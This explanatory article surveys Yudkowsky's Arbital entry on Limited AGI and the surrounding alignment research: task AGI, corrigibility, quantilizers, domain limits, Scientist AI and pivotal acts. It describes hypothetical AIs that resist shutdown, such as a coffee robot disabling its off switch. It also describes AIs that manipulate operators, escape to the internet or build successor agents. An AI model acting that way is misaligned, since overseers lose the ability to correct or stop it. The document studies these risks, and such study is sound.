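# Limited AGI: Arbital's proposal to restrict an AI's domain and power

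## What Arbital's Limited AGI entry proposes

Limited AGI is a proposed approach to AI alignment, the problem of building advanced AI systems that do what people intend. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can learn and reason across many domains. A Limited AGI would be designed not to think or act beyond what its tasks need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out the idea in a short entry for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles.

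Arbital's makers hoped it would succeed Wikipedia, but the project ended in 2017. Yudkowsky wrote about 250,000 words for it, mostly on alignment, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), an announcement by the team that runs the forum LessWrong. The alignment researchers Nate Soares and Paul Christiano also contributed. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* (2025), an introduction to a selection of the pages, suggests that the pages had fewer readers than they deserved because the platform never became popular. In its last years the site barely loaded, and the LessWrong team worked with MIRI to move the public pages to LessWrong. Yudkowsky's *Limited AGI* is now also on the Alignment Forum, which dates its last update to 22 February 2017. A mirror of the old site has the same text.

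### Background ideas

Yudkowsky wrote the entry for readers of the surrounding pages and didn't explain its terms. The standard model of an advanced AI in this literature is the expected-utility agent, which has a utility function that gives every possible outcome a number. For each available plan, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability under that plan and adds up the results. It carries out the plan with the highest total.

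MIRI's *AI Alignment* (2016), the transcript of a talk Yudkowsky gave at Stanford, defends this model. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose will keep paying for taxis around the loop. Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently advanced agent would have lost such circular preferences, and so would behave as if it had a utility function. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adopts the model as the usual one in AI safety but is sceptical of this argument for it.

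Instrumental convergence is the tendency for the same means, such as gaining resources and ability, to be useful for very different goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine rewarded only for fetching coffee. In the version that *Fetch The Coffee!* reproduces, there is a small chance that a person will switch the machine off, and the machine has a button that switches off the person. Pressing the button makes the coffee more likely to arrive, so the best plan includes pressing it, even if the machine has no survival instinct or hatred.

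Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* offers a semi-formal test for whether a class of plans, such as those that acquire more resources, is convergent. The test covers all programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could work as utility functions. The class is convergent if, for at least 90% of these programs, it contains the best plan an agent could find. The 90% threshold is arbitrary, and the test relies on intuitive judgement because nobody can run it. An agent will use every joule of energy within reach if, for each plan it could adopt, there is a slightly better plan that uses one more joule.

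Instrumental convergence is a claim about defaults, and designers can try to build an exception. Arbital's example is an agent with a bounded job and a penalty for side effects, which might acquire only the minimum it needs. If the engineering fails, the agent reverts to the default. Philosophers also dispute how much instrumental convergence helps predict what an agent will do. Tarsney defends the claim that power is a convergent goal, but also proves that no such goal ranks all the options an agent might face. The claim is therefore less useful for prediction than it seems, except perhaps for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

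Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let its operators correct it, change it or shut it down. Instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to resist, because an agent that has been shut down will usually achieve less of its goal. According to Arbital's *Corrigibility*, the aim is an agent with no incentive to deceive its operators, rather than one that would deceive them if it could. This was an open problem when Yudkowsky wrote the entry. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), a machine learning paper, says the existing literature still lacks goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. It presents a method for turning nearly any goal into a corrigible version without loss of performance.

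### Task AGI and Sovereign

The entry concerns task AGI, which carries out a series of orders from people, each of which it can complete with bounded effort and resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie and contrasts it with a Sovereign, an AGI that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own. Yudkowsky's entry calls the Sovereign an "Autonomous AGI". Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, the parent page of the Limited AGI entry, gives the example of painting one car pink. A task AGI that works as intended paints the car and stops. A Sovereign takes no such orders and would decide for itself what is good in the long run and act on that.

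A task can sound small and still be unbounded. In the Stanford talk, Yudkowsky imagined a robot with a utility of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The probability that the cauldron is full never quite reaches 1, so the robot can always gain a little expected utility by pouring more water, and it can also gain some by building other robots to carry on if someone switches it off. A robot with a utility of 1 for a pink car would likewise always gain something by adding another coat of paint or posting a guard on the garage. A task is bounded in Arbital's sense only if the value the agent places on the result stops rising as it puts in more effort.

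Arbital lists four reasons why a task AGI might be easier to make safe than a Sovereign:

- It can consult its users before and during the work, provided that it recognises an ambiguous situation as ambiguous.
- Its developers can limit its power to the level its tasks require. A Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could.
- Its tasks end. Each one occupies a limited region of space and time, and then it is complete.
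- Its users have less to specify. An adequate description of "cure cancer", one that excludes killing the patients, would be difficult to write but might still be simpler than a description of everything people value.

These are hopes about designs that nobody had built, and most of them depend on solving other open problems. Arbital expects only a modest gain, saying that aiming for a task AGI instead of a Sovereign might turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one. One drawback, according to the page, is that a task AGI gives continuing power to whoever gives the orders, which tempts them for as long as they use it, whereas a Sovereign tempts its makers mainly during development.

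Christiano questioned the value of consultation in an exchange with Yudkowsky beneath the page. He argued that a genie that had to consult a person on every medium-term or long-term decision would soon become impractical, and that an agent that predicted the person's answers could do the same work with far fewer interruptions. He expected its wrong predictions to cause ordinary mistakes rather than catastrophes. Yudkowsky thought this underrated the difficulty of predicting people well enough. He argued that a cautious genie could make a burrito without any view of what humanity would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making. He thought it should be much easier to teach an AI to avoid needless side effects, and to report the large ones it expects, than to teach it the whole of human value. Christiano's objection is a serious one for consultation, since the human attention required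 grows with the number of decisions. It has less force against a cap on power, which developers could in principle apply to either design.

Yudkowsky considered Sovereigns perhaps impossibly hard to build, but he advises thinking about them first, because people confront many of the important problems only when they imagine an AI acting alone and without bounds. Those who start from task AGIs may dismiss problems too early. He therefore recommends listing all the problems for a Sovereign and then checking, for each proposed task AGI, which ones have become any easier.

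### The entry itself

Yudkowsky argues that a task AGI "may only need limited material and cognitive powers" because it only has to carry out activities of limited scope. Material powers would include machinery, energy and money, while cognitive powers would include the system's knowledge and how much thinking it can do. To paint a car, for instance, an AI needs paint, a sprayer and some knowledge of surfaces. It has no obvious need for a second factory or a detailed model of the owner's mind, and without them it has fewer ways to do harm.

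The "may" in that sentence matters because a task can have a definite end and still require very broad abilities, as curing cancer could well do. The step from limited tasks to limited powers is therefore a conjecture about particular tasks, and it has to hold for the ones worth doing.

Yudkowsky then connects limitation to the non-adversarial principle, the design rule that no part of an AI should search for ways to defeat its operators. For a Limited AGI, this means "don't run the search" rather than "make sure the search returns the correct answer". If the car's owner is reluctant to have it painted, one approach to safety is to let the AI consider every means of changing the owner's mind and make sure that it settles on an acceptable one. A Limited AGI never considers how to change the owner's mind. The Stanford talk explains why this is preferable: an AI should not look for ways around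 its safeguards even if its programmers expect it to find none, because its safety then depends on the search failing.

Yudkowsky names two obstacles. The first follows from instrumental convergence. More ability and resources help with almost any goal, so the pressure to acquire them would arise in many parts of the system, and designers would have to remove it from all of them.

The other obstacle is that a general intelligence does not have a handmade module for each subject, such as one for cars and another for planes, so its makers cannot simply build the two at different levels of ability. Yudkowsky also criticizes people who propose to limit an AGI's ambitions by leaving out "drive" or "emotion", because an expected-utility agent has no such component to remove. To know which limits are easy to impose, developers would first need a good understanding of the system's internal processes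 and of which abilities can naturally be separated.

The rest of the entry links limitation to other ideas in a sentence each. Yudkowsky describes mild optimization, or seeking an adequate solution and then stopping, as a very general kind of limitation. Behaviorism, in this context, would limit how closely an AI can model other minds. He counts low impact and "taskishness" (wanting or trying to do only a bounded amount) as hybrids of alignment and limitation. He also suggests that limitation may be part of corrigibility, since an agent building an imperfectly aligned assistant would probably want to limit it. The last link is to the minimality principle, which favours the least dangerous plan that is sufficient.

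The entry covers all of this in about 350 words. Yudkowsky does not formally define a Limited AGI, work through an example or cite an experiment, and the copy on the Alignment Forum has no comments. The category was also unsettled on Arbital. Three of the research problems on the corrigibility page are marked as really being about limited AI, one of them with a note that it should be filed there instead. The entry is best read as a label for a family of proposals, with a warning about the difficulties they share.

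### MIRI's changing strategy

The entry dates from a particular phase in MIRI's thinking. In its own history, MIRI (2024) says that Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky concluded that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. From roughly 2006 to 2012 it built communities concerned with rationality and existential risk. In 2013 its main focus became the theory of how agents reason and decide.

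By the end of 2017, MIRI's strategy centred on the task AGI. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. To reach one, humanity would need a stable period in which to work out what it wants, and before that an end to the "acute risk period" in which AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. Ending that period would require some new technology. MIRI thought the most likely way to get it in time was to have task AGIs carry out a fairly small set of science and engineering jobs. These systems should have only the capabilities their purpose required, because each further capability would make alignment harder. MIRI called such a system a "minimal aligned AGI".

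Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained in *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* that "minimal" referred to the AGI's capability. Some readers had taken it to mean a minimally aligned AGI, with as little safety work as developers could get away with. Bensinger wrote that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and keep its capabilities to the minimum. A good design should also work, or fail safely, if the system turned out much smarter than intended. He added that MIRI was describing what it would be least surprised to see if things went well, and had no plan to build an AGI itself.

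In the discussion below that post, someone asked whether developers could leave a safety problem unsolved and keep the system small enough that the problem wouldn't appear. One commenter replied that a project relying heavily on this would probably be in serious trouble. The commenter saw more promise in a system that "won't even try to run searches" for solutions nobody wants. This wording is close to that of Yudkowsky's entry.

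In the same discussion, a commenter named Issa said MIRI had moved from a one-step plan (build a Sovereign) to a two-step plan (build a task AGI first, then a Sovereign), and perhaps to three steps with the minimal aligned AGI. Issa complained that MIRI had never explained even the first change. MIRI also left it out of its later account of its history. The 2017 post confirms MIRI's position by then, but when and why MIRI changed its plan remains unclear.

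The 2017 strategy also required developers to know which problem each part of their system was working on, much as Yudkowsky's entry requires them to know which of the system's abilities can be separated. MIRI began a research programme that year to find new foundations for AI, outside the usual machine learning methods, and to identify parts of cognition that people could readily understand. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares, then executive director, wrote that the programme had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares could not tell whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. The failure removed one possible source of the understanding that developers would need to build a Limited AGI, although the programme did not test Limited AGI itself.

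After a period of searching for other plans, MIRI changed course again in 2023. It continued its research but gave priority to policy and communications, and began to seek an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. MIRI said it made the change because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and policymakers had taken the risk more seriously than it expected. According to the 2024 account, Yudkowsky and Soares had come to believe that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting technical alignment.

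## What counts as limiting an AI

The Limited AGI entry relies on a distinction that Yudkowsky doesn't explain there. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* sets out three ways to avoid harm from an advanced AI in a given domain:

- Direction: the AI wants to do the right thing in that domain, and understands well enough which actions are good or bad.
- Limitation: the AI doesn't think or act in that domain, because its developers haven't aligned it there.
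- Opposition: the developers assume that the AI would act wrongly if it could, and try to stop it from succeeding.

Suppose an AI suddenly receives an internet feed. A well-directed AI would use the feed to do good. A limited AI would do nothing with it, because its programmers haven't approved the internet as a subject for it to think about. Developers who relied on opposition would try to keep the AI off the internet by disconnecting its computers from every network. They would also put the processors in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, in case the AI learned to transmit phone signals by manipulating its memory.

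Directing an AI can require much more than limiting it, as a shutdown button shows. Under direction, the AI must want the button to exist and to reflect what the operators decide at the time. It must not want to influence whether they press it, and it must want a press to cause an orderly shutdown and nothing else. Limitation requires only that the AI never think about the button or plan around it. Opposition could mean installing a large lever that cuts the electricity if the AI fails to shut down.

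Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* explains how simple attempts at direction go wrong. An AI that wants its shutdown button to exist may still want nobody to press it. If the AI accepts a press whenever the operators want one, it has a reason to influence what they want. An AI that has to shut down after a press may first build a second agent to finish its task. Limitation would avoid these problems if an AI could leave the button out of its model of the world, but it is uncertain whether an AI could do this.

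### Why opposition is a fallback

Direction satisfies the non-adversarial principle because the developers don't mind if the AI's search succeeds, and limitation satisfies it because the AI never runs the search. Under opposition, the AI does search for a way to do harm, and the developers hope it finds nothing.

Arbital gives two main reasons not to depend on that hope. First, the AI may consider a kind of strategy that its developers never imagined, so they could hardly be confident that they had blocked every route. The phone-signal trick is a poor guide to this danger because a person has already thought of it. Second, the design is wasteful, like a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast.

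The principle still allows oppositional measures. A nuclear power plant has a containment shell, but its operators don't plan a meltdown on the assumption that the shell will hold. Arbital likewise recommends keeping an AI under development off the internet while designing it as if it will get access "on some random Tuesday". If the AI then tries to escape, the developers should be astonished and look for the assumption that failed. Whether an AI is limited in Arbital's sense therefore depends on what it would think about and do if such barriers disappeared.

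### Limits on domains of thought

The limited AI in the internet example may think only about subjects on a whitelist, so it ignores the feed even though nobody has forbidden it. With a blacklist, the AI could think about anything except known dangers, so the list wouldn't block a danger that nobody had foreseen.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2022 work of online fiction. Engineers in an imaginary civilisation draw up principles for a machine that must do one bounded job without destroying the world. They develop the theory in case of an emergency, but consider it unwise to build the machine unless one occurs. The principles include whitelisting and "domaining", which means that the machine should learn only what its task requires and should preferably reason about separate subjects separately. For example, while it designs part of a molecular manipulator, it shouldn't also be reasoning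 about its operators.

Domaining is stricter than a simple whitelist, which could approve two subjects and let the AI combine them. Yudkowsky argues that much of the danger comes from reasoning across domains. An AI might know some chemistry and know how its operators inspect its work, but it would have to combine the two to design a harmful substance that passes inspection.

The fictional engineers also set different limits for different parts of the machine. The part that makes plans considers only the results of its own stage of the work. A separate part can look further ahead and answer yes or no to whether a plan has long-range effects, but the planner can't use those answers to improve the plan. These limits apply to particular jobs inside the system, and the system as a whole may still know a good deal.

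### Limits on models of minds

A behaviorist genie is a task AGI that doesn't model minds beyond an approved level of detail. It could still be extremely good at understanding physical objects and technology. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes several problems that this restriction might prevent. The AI would be less able to manipulate its programmers without a detailed model of them, and it would have somewhat more trouble improving itself. The restriction would also guard against "mindcrime", in which an AI simulates a person in such detail that the simulation is itself a person who can be harmed.

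The developers would need a reliable way to tell when the AI was modelling a human, including when it modelled something that people affect, which could include traffic or prices. Human monitors could approve each new subject, but they would struggle if the AI tried to open a new area of human modelling every second.

A commenter below the page doubted that the restriction would make alignment much easier. The commenter argued that if developers could control an AI only until it started thinking about people, something would be deeply wrong with it and would probably cause trouble in another way. This is a good reason not to use the restriction to hide a known fault, but a weaker objection to the proposal itself, because Arbital says that a behaviorist genie would still need most of the other work on task AGI and corrigibility.

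### Limits on self-modification

Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an AI that is built from algorithms people understand and doesn't extensively modify itself. Its power might come from running on a very large computing cluster. People would continuously monitor its processes and the problems it was working on. In Arbital's example, it might solve protein folding and design nanotechnology.

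An AI won't necessarily stay limited just because its developers intended it to be. Humans can't rewrite their own brains, but they invented calculators because they wanted to do arithmetic differently. An AI that preferred to think differently might likewise build a tool outside itself to do so, without changing its own code.

It is also unclear what counts as self-modification. One commenter saw no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems designing other AI systems. Another asked about an agent that keeps replacing the features it uses to interpret data with better ones. Someone replied that the test could be whether people still understand the algorithm afterwards. By this test, ordinary neural network training doesn't count as self-improvement in the relevant sense. On that view, the system may change, but there is a limit on how far it can change beyond its developers'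 understanding.

### Limits on effort

Mild optimization restricts how hard an AI searches for a better result, whatever the subject. A simple version is satisficing, or accepting any plan that meets a set standard. Arbital's *Mild optimization* considers an AI that may carry out any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing one pink car. This rule permits a modest plan, but also an enormous project that raises the chance to 99.999999%. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, makes a similar point about an AI that must produce at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, and that plan would pass. A satisficer might also build a maximizer to do the job.

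Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, proposed a more precise alternative called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The developers start with a trusted distribution that gives each available action a probability, which could be how likely a person is to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and keeps the top fraction, q, of the distribution. It then picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. The agent imitates the distribution when q is 1 and approaches a maximizer as q approaches 0.

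Narrowing the choice to a fraction q can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/q. For any kind of harm, therefore:

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted distribution

If an AI chooses among a million equally likely stock trades, one of which would crash the market, the trusted distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer keeps the 10,000 trades with the highest expected profit. The dangerous trade could be among them, since crashing the market may be very profitable, but the AI would pick it with a probability of only one in ten thousand. With q = 0.000001, only one trade remains, and it could be the one that causes the crash. The formula's upper bound on the probability of a crash is then 1, which provides no guarantee.

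Among strategies that keep expected harm within this limit, quantilizing achieves the highest expected utility. It also offers some protection against delegation, because a quantilizer is unlikely to build a maximizer if doing so would be bizarre under the trusted distribution, however well the maximizer would perform. Arbital considers this the most important idea in the proposal.

### What the trusted distribution must satisfy

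The guarantee depends on the distribution the AI draws from. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the safe case to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, but leaves open where a trusted distribution would come from. Taylor and colleagues point out that a random action from the distribution has to be safe, and a random action from its top 1% has to be likely to solve the task. These requirements conflict when the task is far beyond the abilities of the people whose actions the AI draws on. If fewer than one in a billion of their plans would cure cancer, a random plan from the top 1% will almost certainly fail.

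The distribution must also be free of large hidden benefits that offset hidden harms. *When to use quantilization* explains that Taylor's guarantee assumes any effects missing from the AI's utility function are harmful or neutral. Ordinary human actions may have enormous unseen effects in both directions that roughly cancel out. A quantilizer could keep the harmful effects and lose the beneficial ones, and the expected loss would have no limit unless q was 1. The post concludes that quantilizing might suit tasks where a small improvement on a human demonstrator is enough, and that experiments will have to show whether any important task qualifies.

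In practice, developers would probably have to learn the distribution from examples of human behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) studies a related method that keeps an AI's behaviour close to a learned imitation of a trusted policy. A cautious imitator has to give some probability to actions the trusted person would never take, because it has too little data to rule them out. An AI can therefore stay close to the imitation without staying close to the person. A quantilizer would have the same problem. If a person would cause a disaster once in a billion actions but the imitation would do so once in ten thousand, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do so as often as once in a hundred.

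Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. If an AI quantilizes two decisions separately with q = 0.01, the probability of a particular pair of actions can rise by a factor of 10,000, instead of 100. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it generalises from a case in which the harm from each decision is independent of the others, an assumption that fails when harm arises only from a combination of actions.

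Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe an agent that relies on a trusted mentor in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. The agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a very large negative reward is possible. After a long run of high rewards, it avoids novel schemes that might plausibly lead to the negative one. A separate mechanism hands control to the mentor whenever the predicted value falls below a threshold. They proved that the agent's average performance catches up with that of its best mentor over time. They also proved that no event in a broad class of simply describable events happens under the agent's control unless a mentor has caused it before. The design restricts novel actions more than thought, since the agent can still consider the schemes it avoids.

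### Taskishness and low impact

Arbital's Limited AGI entry counts taskishness as a hybrid because it involves both alignment, in what the AI wants, and limitation, in how its activity is bounded at every level of its internal organisation. The 2022 list applies such bounds to the smallest steps. For example, a process looks for ten members of a category rather than all of them, and stops searching after five minutes even if it has found nothing.

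A low-impact AI tries to avoid large side effects. Arbital's *Low impact* considers lowering each plan's score in proportion to how far its expected outcome is from what would happen if the AI did nothing. The AI avoids large-scale plans because it prefers not to carry them out, though it may still think about them. Low impact is therefore partly a form of direction and can fail in the same way.

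An AI that has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible might take other actions to keep the world's death rate where it was. Taylor and colleagues suggest that an AI building a house might prevent the owner from entering it, since living there would affect the owner's life and the local economy. Designers could exempt everything that follows from completing the task, but if the task were to paint a car pink, the exemption would also cover paint made of nanomachines that keep replicating. To tell that effect from a harmless one, such as the owner noticing that the car is pink, the AI seems to need some idea of which effects people mind. Low impact was appealing because designers might not have to specify this. Mild optimization could help, because an AI that stopped reducing its impact once it was fairly low would be less likely to find the flaws in the impact measure.

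### Scientist AI

LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is working on a "Scientist AI", whose restrictions are almost the opposite of a behaviorist genie's. Bengio and colleagues proposed it in 2025. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) divide agency into affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They aim to restrict the first two while making the system as intelligent as possible. Its model of the world would cover everything from the motion of particles to the behaviour of humans and other AIs.

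The Scientist AI has two parts. A generator proposes hypotheses and explanations, and an estimator judges how probable they are. The estimator has to be neutral, so its training must give it no information about whether its predictions led to good or bad results. The developers also label statements in the training data with their sources, so the statement "the Earth is flat" becomes evidence that someone wrote it, not evidence about the Earth's shape. The system wouldn't run its own experiments. If two theories fitted the evidence equally well, it would average their predictions and have no drive to find out which was right.

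Scientist AI is therefore limited in its actions and preferences, but not in the subjects it can reason about. This is an advantage over domain limits if an AI can infer the knowledge its developers leave out. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues consider a safety method unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on an AI's ignorance of a discoverable fact, and none of the eight research areas in their survey is about restricting knowledge. Scientist AI depends instead on removing preferences from a very capable predictor. One method for doing this requires the system to estimate accurately what would happen if it gave different answers, which Fornasiere and colleagues say is still an open problem. They also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail for AI agents that people don't fully trust. In Arbital's terms, this counts as opposing the agent, even if the guardrail itself is limited.

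### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable is generally available and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

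Anthropic introduced this arrangement in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When a user sent Fable 5 certain requests, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that these included some requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic had set them cautiously, so they sometimes caught harmless requests.

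Rerouting resembles limitation in that the stronger model doesn't answer the dangerous question, so there is no answer for a further safeguard to block. But the restriction lies outside the model, which keeps all the abilities that approved users of Mythos can use. The restriction also works like a blacklist, since Fable handles everything the safeguards don't catch. If they miss a request, no limit in Arbital's sense stops the model from thinking about it, although its training may lead it to refuse.

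Fable is therefore not a limited AI by Arbital's definition. Its safeguards aren't a clear case of opposition either, because Anthropic describes them as protection against misuse by people, while Arbital's categories concern what an AI would do of its own accord. Anthropic has limited the public's access to some of the model's abilities. To limit the model itself, Anthropic would have to ensure that Fable didn't use those abilities even during an unrelated job, such as repairing a program, when no user had asked about hacking.

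## Whether a limited AI could do enough to matter

A limited AI is of little use if another project soon builds a dangerous AGI without the limits. Yudkowsky (2017) answers this problem with the minimality principle, under which the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that would stop the AGIs built soon afterwards from destroying the world. An action large enough to do this is called a pivotal act.

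### The minimality argument

The argument has four premises:

- When people build the first sufficiently advanced AI, each small increase in its power makes it a little more dangerous.
- Other projects will soon build AGI, and one of them will destroy the world if nothing prevents it.
- Some pivotal act would prevent it.
- An AGI could perform that act without every kind of thinking that makes AGI dangerous.

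If all four are true, developers should build only what the act needs, because any further ability adds danger for no benefit.

Yudkowsky calls a plan "least dangerous" if it needs the least dangerous thinking, even if its actions look riskier than those of other plans. For example, building molecular machines sounds more alarming than persuading governments to halt AI development, but an AI could perhaps design the machines while knowing little about people. It would need detailed models of human minds to persuade governments, and those models would also help it manipulate its operators.

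The same rule applies to individual thoughts. As with domaining, most of an AGI's routine searches would stay inside one domain. Yudkowsky accepts that it may occasionally have to search for strategies across every domain it knows, but it would need permission each time, and the operators would check the results before it continued.

### Power, danger and rival projects

More power probably brings more danger if nothing else changes, but the danger may not rise smoothly. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky describes a threshold above which an AI could, for instance, get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to assemble molecular machinery. He argues that a misaligned AI above this threshold would kill everyone, so its developers couldn't try again. Limiting an AI to the minimum power it needs may improve the odds, but if a pivotal act requires an AI above the threshold, a serious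 mistake would still be fatal.

The evidence supports the claim that rivals would follow quickly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

A rival's AGI wouldn't necessarily destroy the world, even if it came soon after the first. In a discussion of pivotal acts, one commenter suggested that the leading project could leave its rivals alone and use a safe AI to make people harder to harm, for example by deploying vaccines against new viruses. The commenter later conceded that less cautious projects might overtake a leader that spent time and money on safety.

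### Why weakness is not enough

In points 5 to 7 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues against the hope that a limited AI could be safe simply because it is weak. Point 5 is that developers can't solve the problem by building a very weak system, because somebody else will build a stronger one. He notes that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't stop a rival laboratory.

According to point 6, developers must therefore align an AI well enough for at least one very large task. Yudkowsky's usual example is to burn all GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI systems. He doesn't recommend this, because the AI's nanomachines would have to find chips across a complicated open world, which would make alignment harder than necessary. He calls it a "mild overestimate" of the power a pivotal act requires. He considers every known pivotal act politically unacceptable and uses the GPU example as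 a stand-in. This makes it hard for others to judge whether a suitable act exists.

Point 7 is that there is no weak pivotal act. Such an act would have to be easy enough for a passively safe AI, powerful enough to stop every other AGI project, and beyond what people can already do. Yudkowsky sees no reason why any act should meet all three conditions. Preventing AGI everywhere takes a lot of power, and people who can't work out how to do it would be relying on an AI that can think of things they can't.

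This is a good reason not to rely on weakness alone, but it isn't a proof. An AI can do ordinary work quickly and in enormous quantities, so a task could be impractical for people today without requiring deeper thought than theirs. It is unclear whether any such task would stop other AGI projects.

Yudkowsky's argument is consistent with wanting a minimal AGI, because the minimal AGI he has in mind would still be dangerous. He compares an AGI performing a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which is safe only while its operators maintain the design properties that prevent a meltdown. Limiting the AI would give developers fewer dangerous abilities to manage, but they would still have to align it in whatever domain the pivotal act requires.

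One participant in an online discussion of task AGI sketched an AI that would think only about a particular five cubic feet of space, in which it would build something like a nanofactory. It would reason mostly at the level of a junior engineer, with rare, short bursts at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. Another participant objected that an AI could ignore everything outside its workspace and still affect the outside world, perhaps by releasing as much waste heat as a nuclear weapon. The first replied that people could put the workspace in Antarctica and monitor it, and that the waste would at least not be designed to escape their notice.

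The claim that restricted thinking is enough for a pivotal act rests on the proposer's hunch that this ability would get humanity at least 80% of the way to safety. Nobody knew how to control an AI's thoughts in this way, and the proposer didn't know what research would make it possible.

### Whether a bounded task is easier to align

In the same discussion, another commenter questioned whether developers should expect a bounded task to be easier than the whole of human values. The example was an AI that has to put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects. "Undesirable" is complex to define because it depends on everything people care about, but "the utility function of a given agent" may have a short mathematical definition. If so, an AI could identify the people around it as agents, infer their utility functions and act on those functions.

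Yudkowsky replied that this would be easier if humans had a utility function and knew what it was. Developers would have to gather data from AIs that are still safe and use it to predict what people would want from options that only a far more intelligent AI could create. They couldn't ask people to rate those options, because such an AI could fool the raters. He thought corrigibility would be much easier to train.

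The objection is strongest against low-impact designs, which need some account of which effects matter. It is weaker against a limit on what the AI thinks about, because developers can specify a volume of space without mentioning human values. Another participant conceded that giving an AI human values might be easier in theory, but doubted that anyone could get such a system working within a few years of the first AGI. That delay is a serious problem if rivals are only months behind.

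### Objections to planning a pivotal act

Even if a limited AGI could perform a pivotal act, planning one could make the world more dangerous. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Andrew Critch (2022) criticises plans to shut down all other AGI projects by force, which could mean hacking competitors, destroying their hardware or threatening them. He argues that a company with such a plan would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary. Outsiders would distrust the company, and its own staff might come to distrust one another. Rival companies would fear an attack, so they would race harder and take more risks.

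Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that someone will probably build an unsafe one if the world allows it. He denies that the first company to build AGI must therefore stop the others itself. He thinks the company will probably develop other surprising capabilities first, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders to win support for regulation. Critch does want humanity to have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, but doesn't want AGI companies to plan them. A commenter replied that supporters of pivotal acts disagree with Critch because they are much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions to act, not because they are making a logical mistake.

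In a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no AI weak enough to be safe could perform a pivotal act alone. He concludes that no single institution should try, and that companies and states could instead share the work of making the internet far more secure and installing devices that shut down computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied that the plan sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused.

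Critch's proposal matters for Limited AGI because it could reduce what the AI has to do. Another commenter said that a plan with less political ability behind it needs more technical ability. If governments enforced the rules, an AI might only have to find security flaws or check compliance, and developers could limit it much more tightly. Yudkowsky's argument that a pivotal act requires a dangerous AI is strongest when one project has to act alone against everyone else.

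A company acting alone would also face the moral hazard that Arbital concedes, since a task AGI still tempts the people who give it orders. Limiting the AI doesn't remove this temptation, because an AGI with just enough power to disable every rival would still give its operators that power. One critic of the minimality principle predicted that a pivotal act would anger many people, and that the operators would then use the AGI again to protect themselves. They could end up ruling the world without legitimacy.

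### Christiano's pseudo-genie

A limited AI may also be less useful because it depends on people. In his 2015 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano objected that consulting people would be impractical, partly because the effort could grow exponentially. To make a long-term decision, people might have to consult other AI systems, which would need human decisions of their own.

Christiano argued that developers could convert any safe genie into the kind of predicting agent he preferred, a "pseudo-genie". It would consult a person on only a small, random share of the occasions when the original genie would, and act on its predictions the rest of the time. He claimed that the pseudo-genie would fail catastrophically only if it made an inaccurate prediction or if the original genie would also have failed. He also made the stronger claim that, if the person behaved sensibly, the inaccurate prediction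 would have to be obviously and badly wrong. For example, he thought a pseudo-genie would easily predict that its user wouldn't give an order that led to the user's death.

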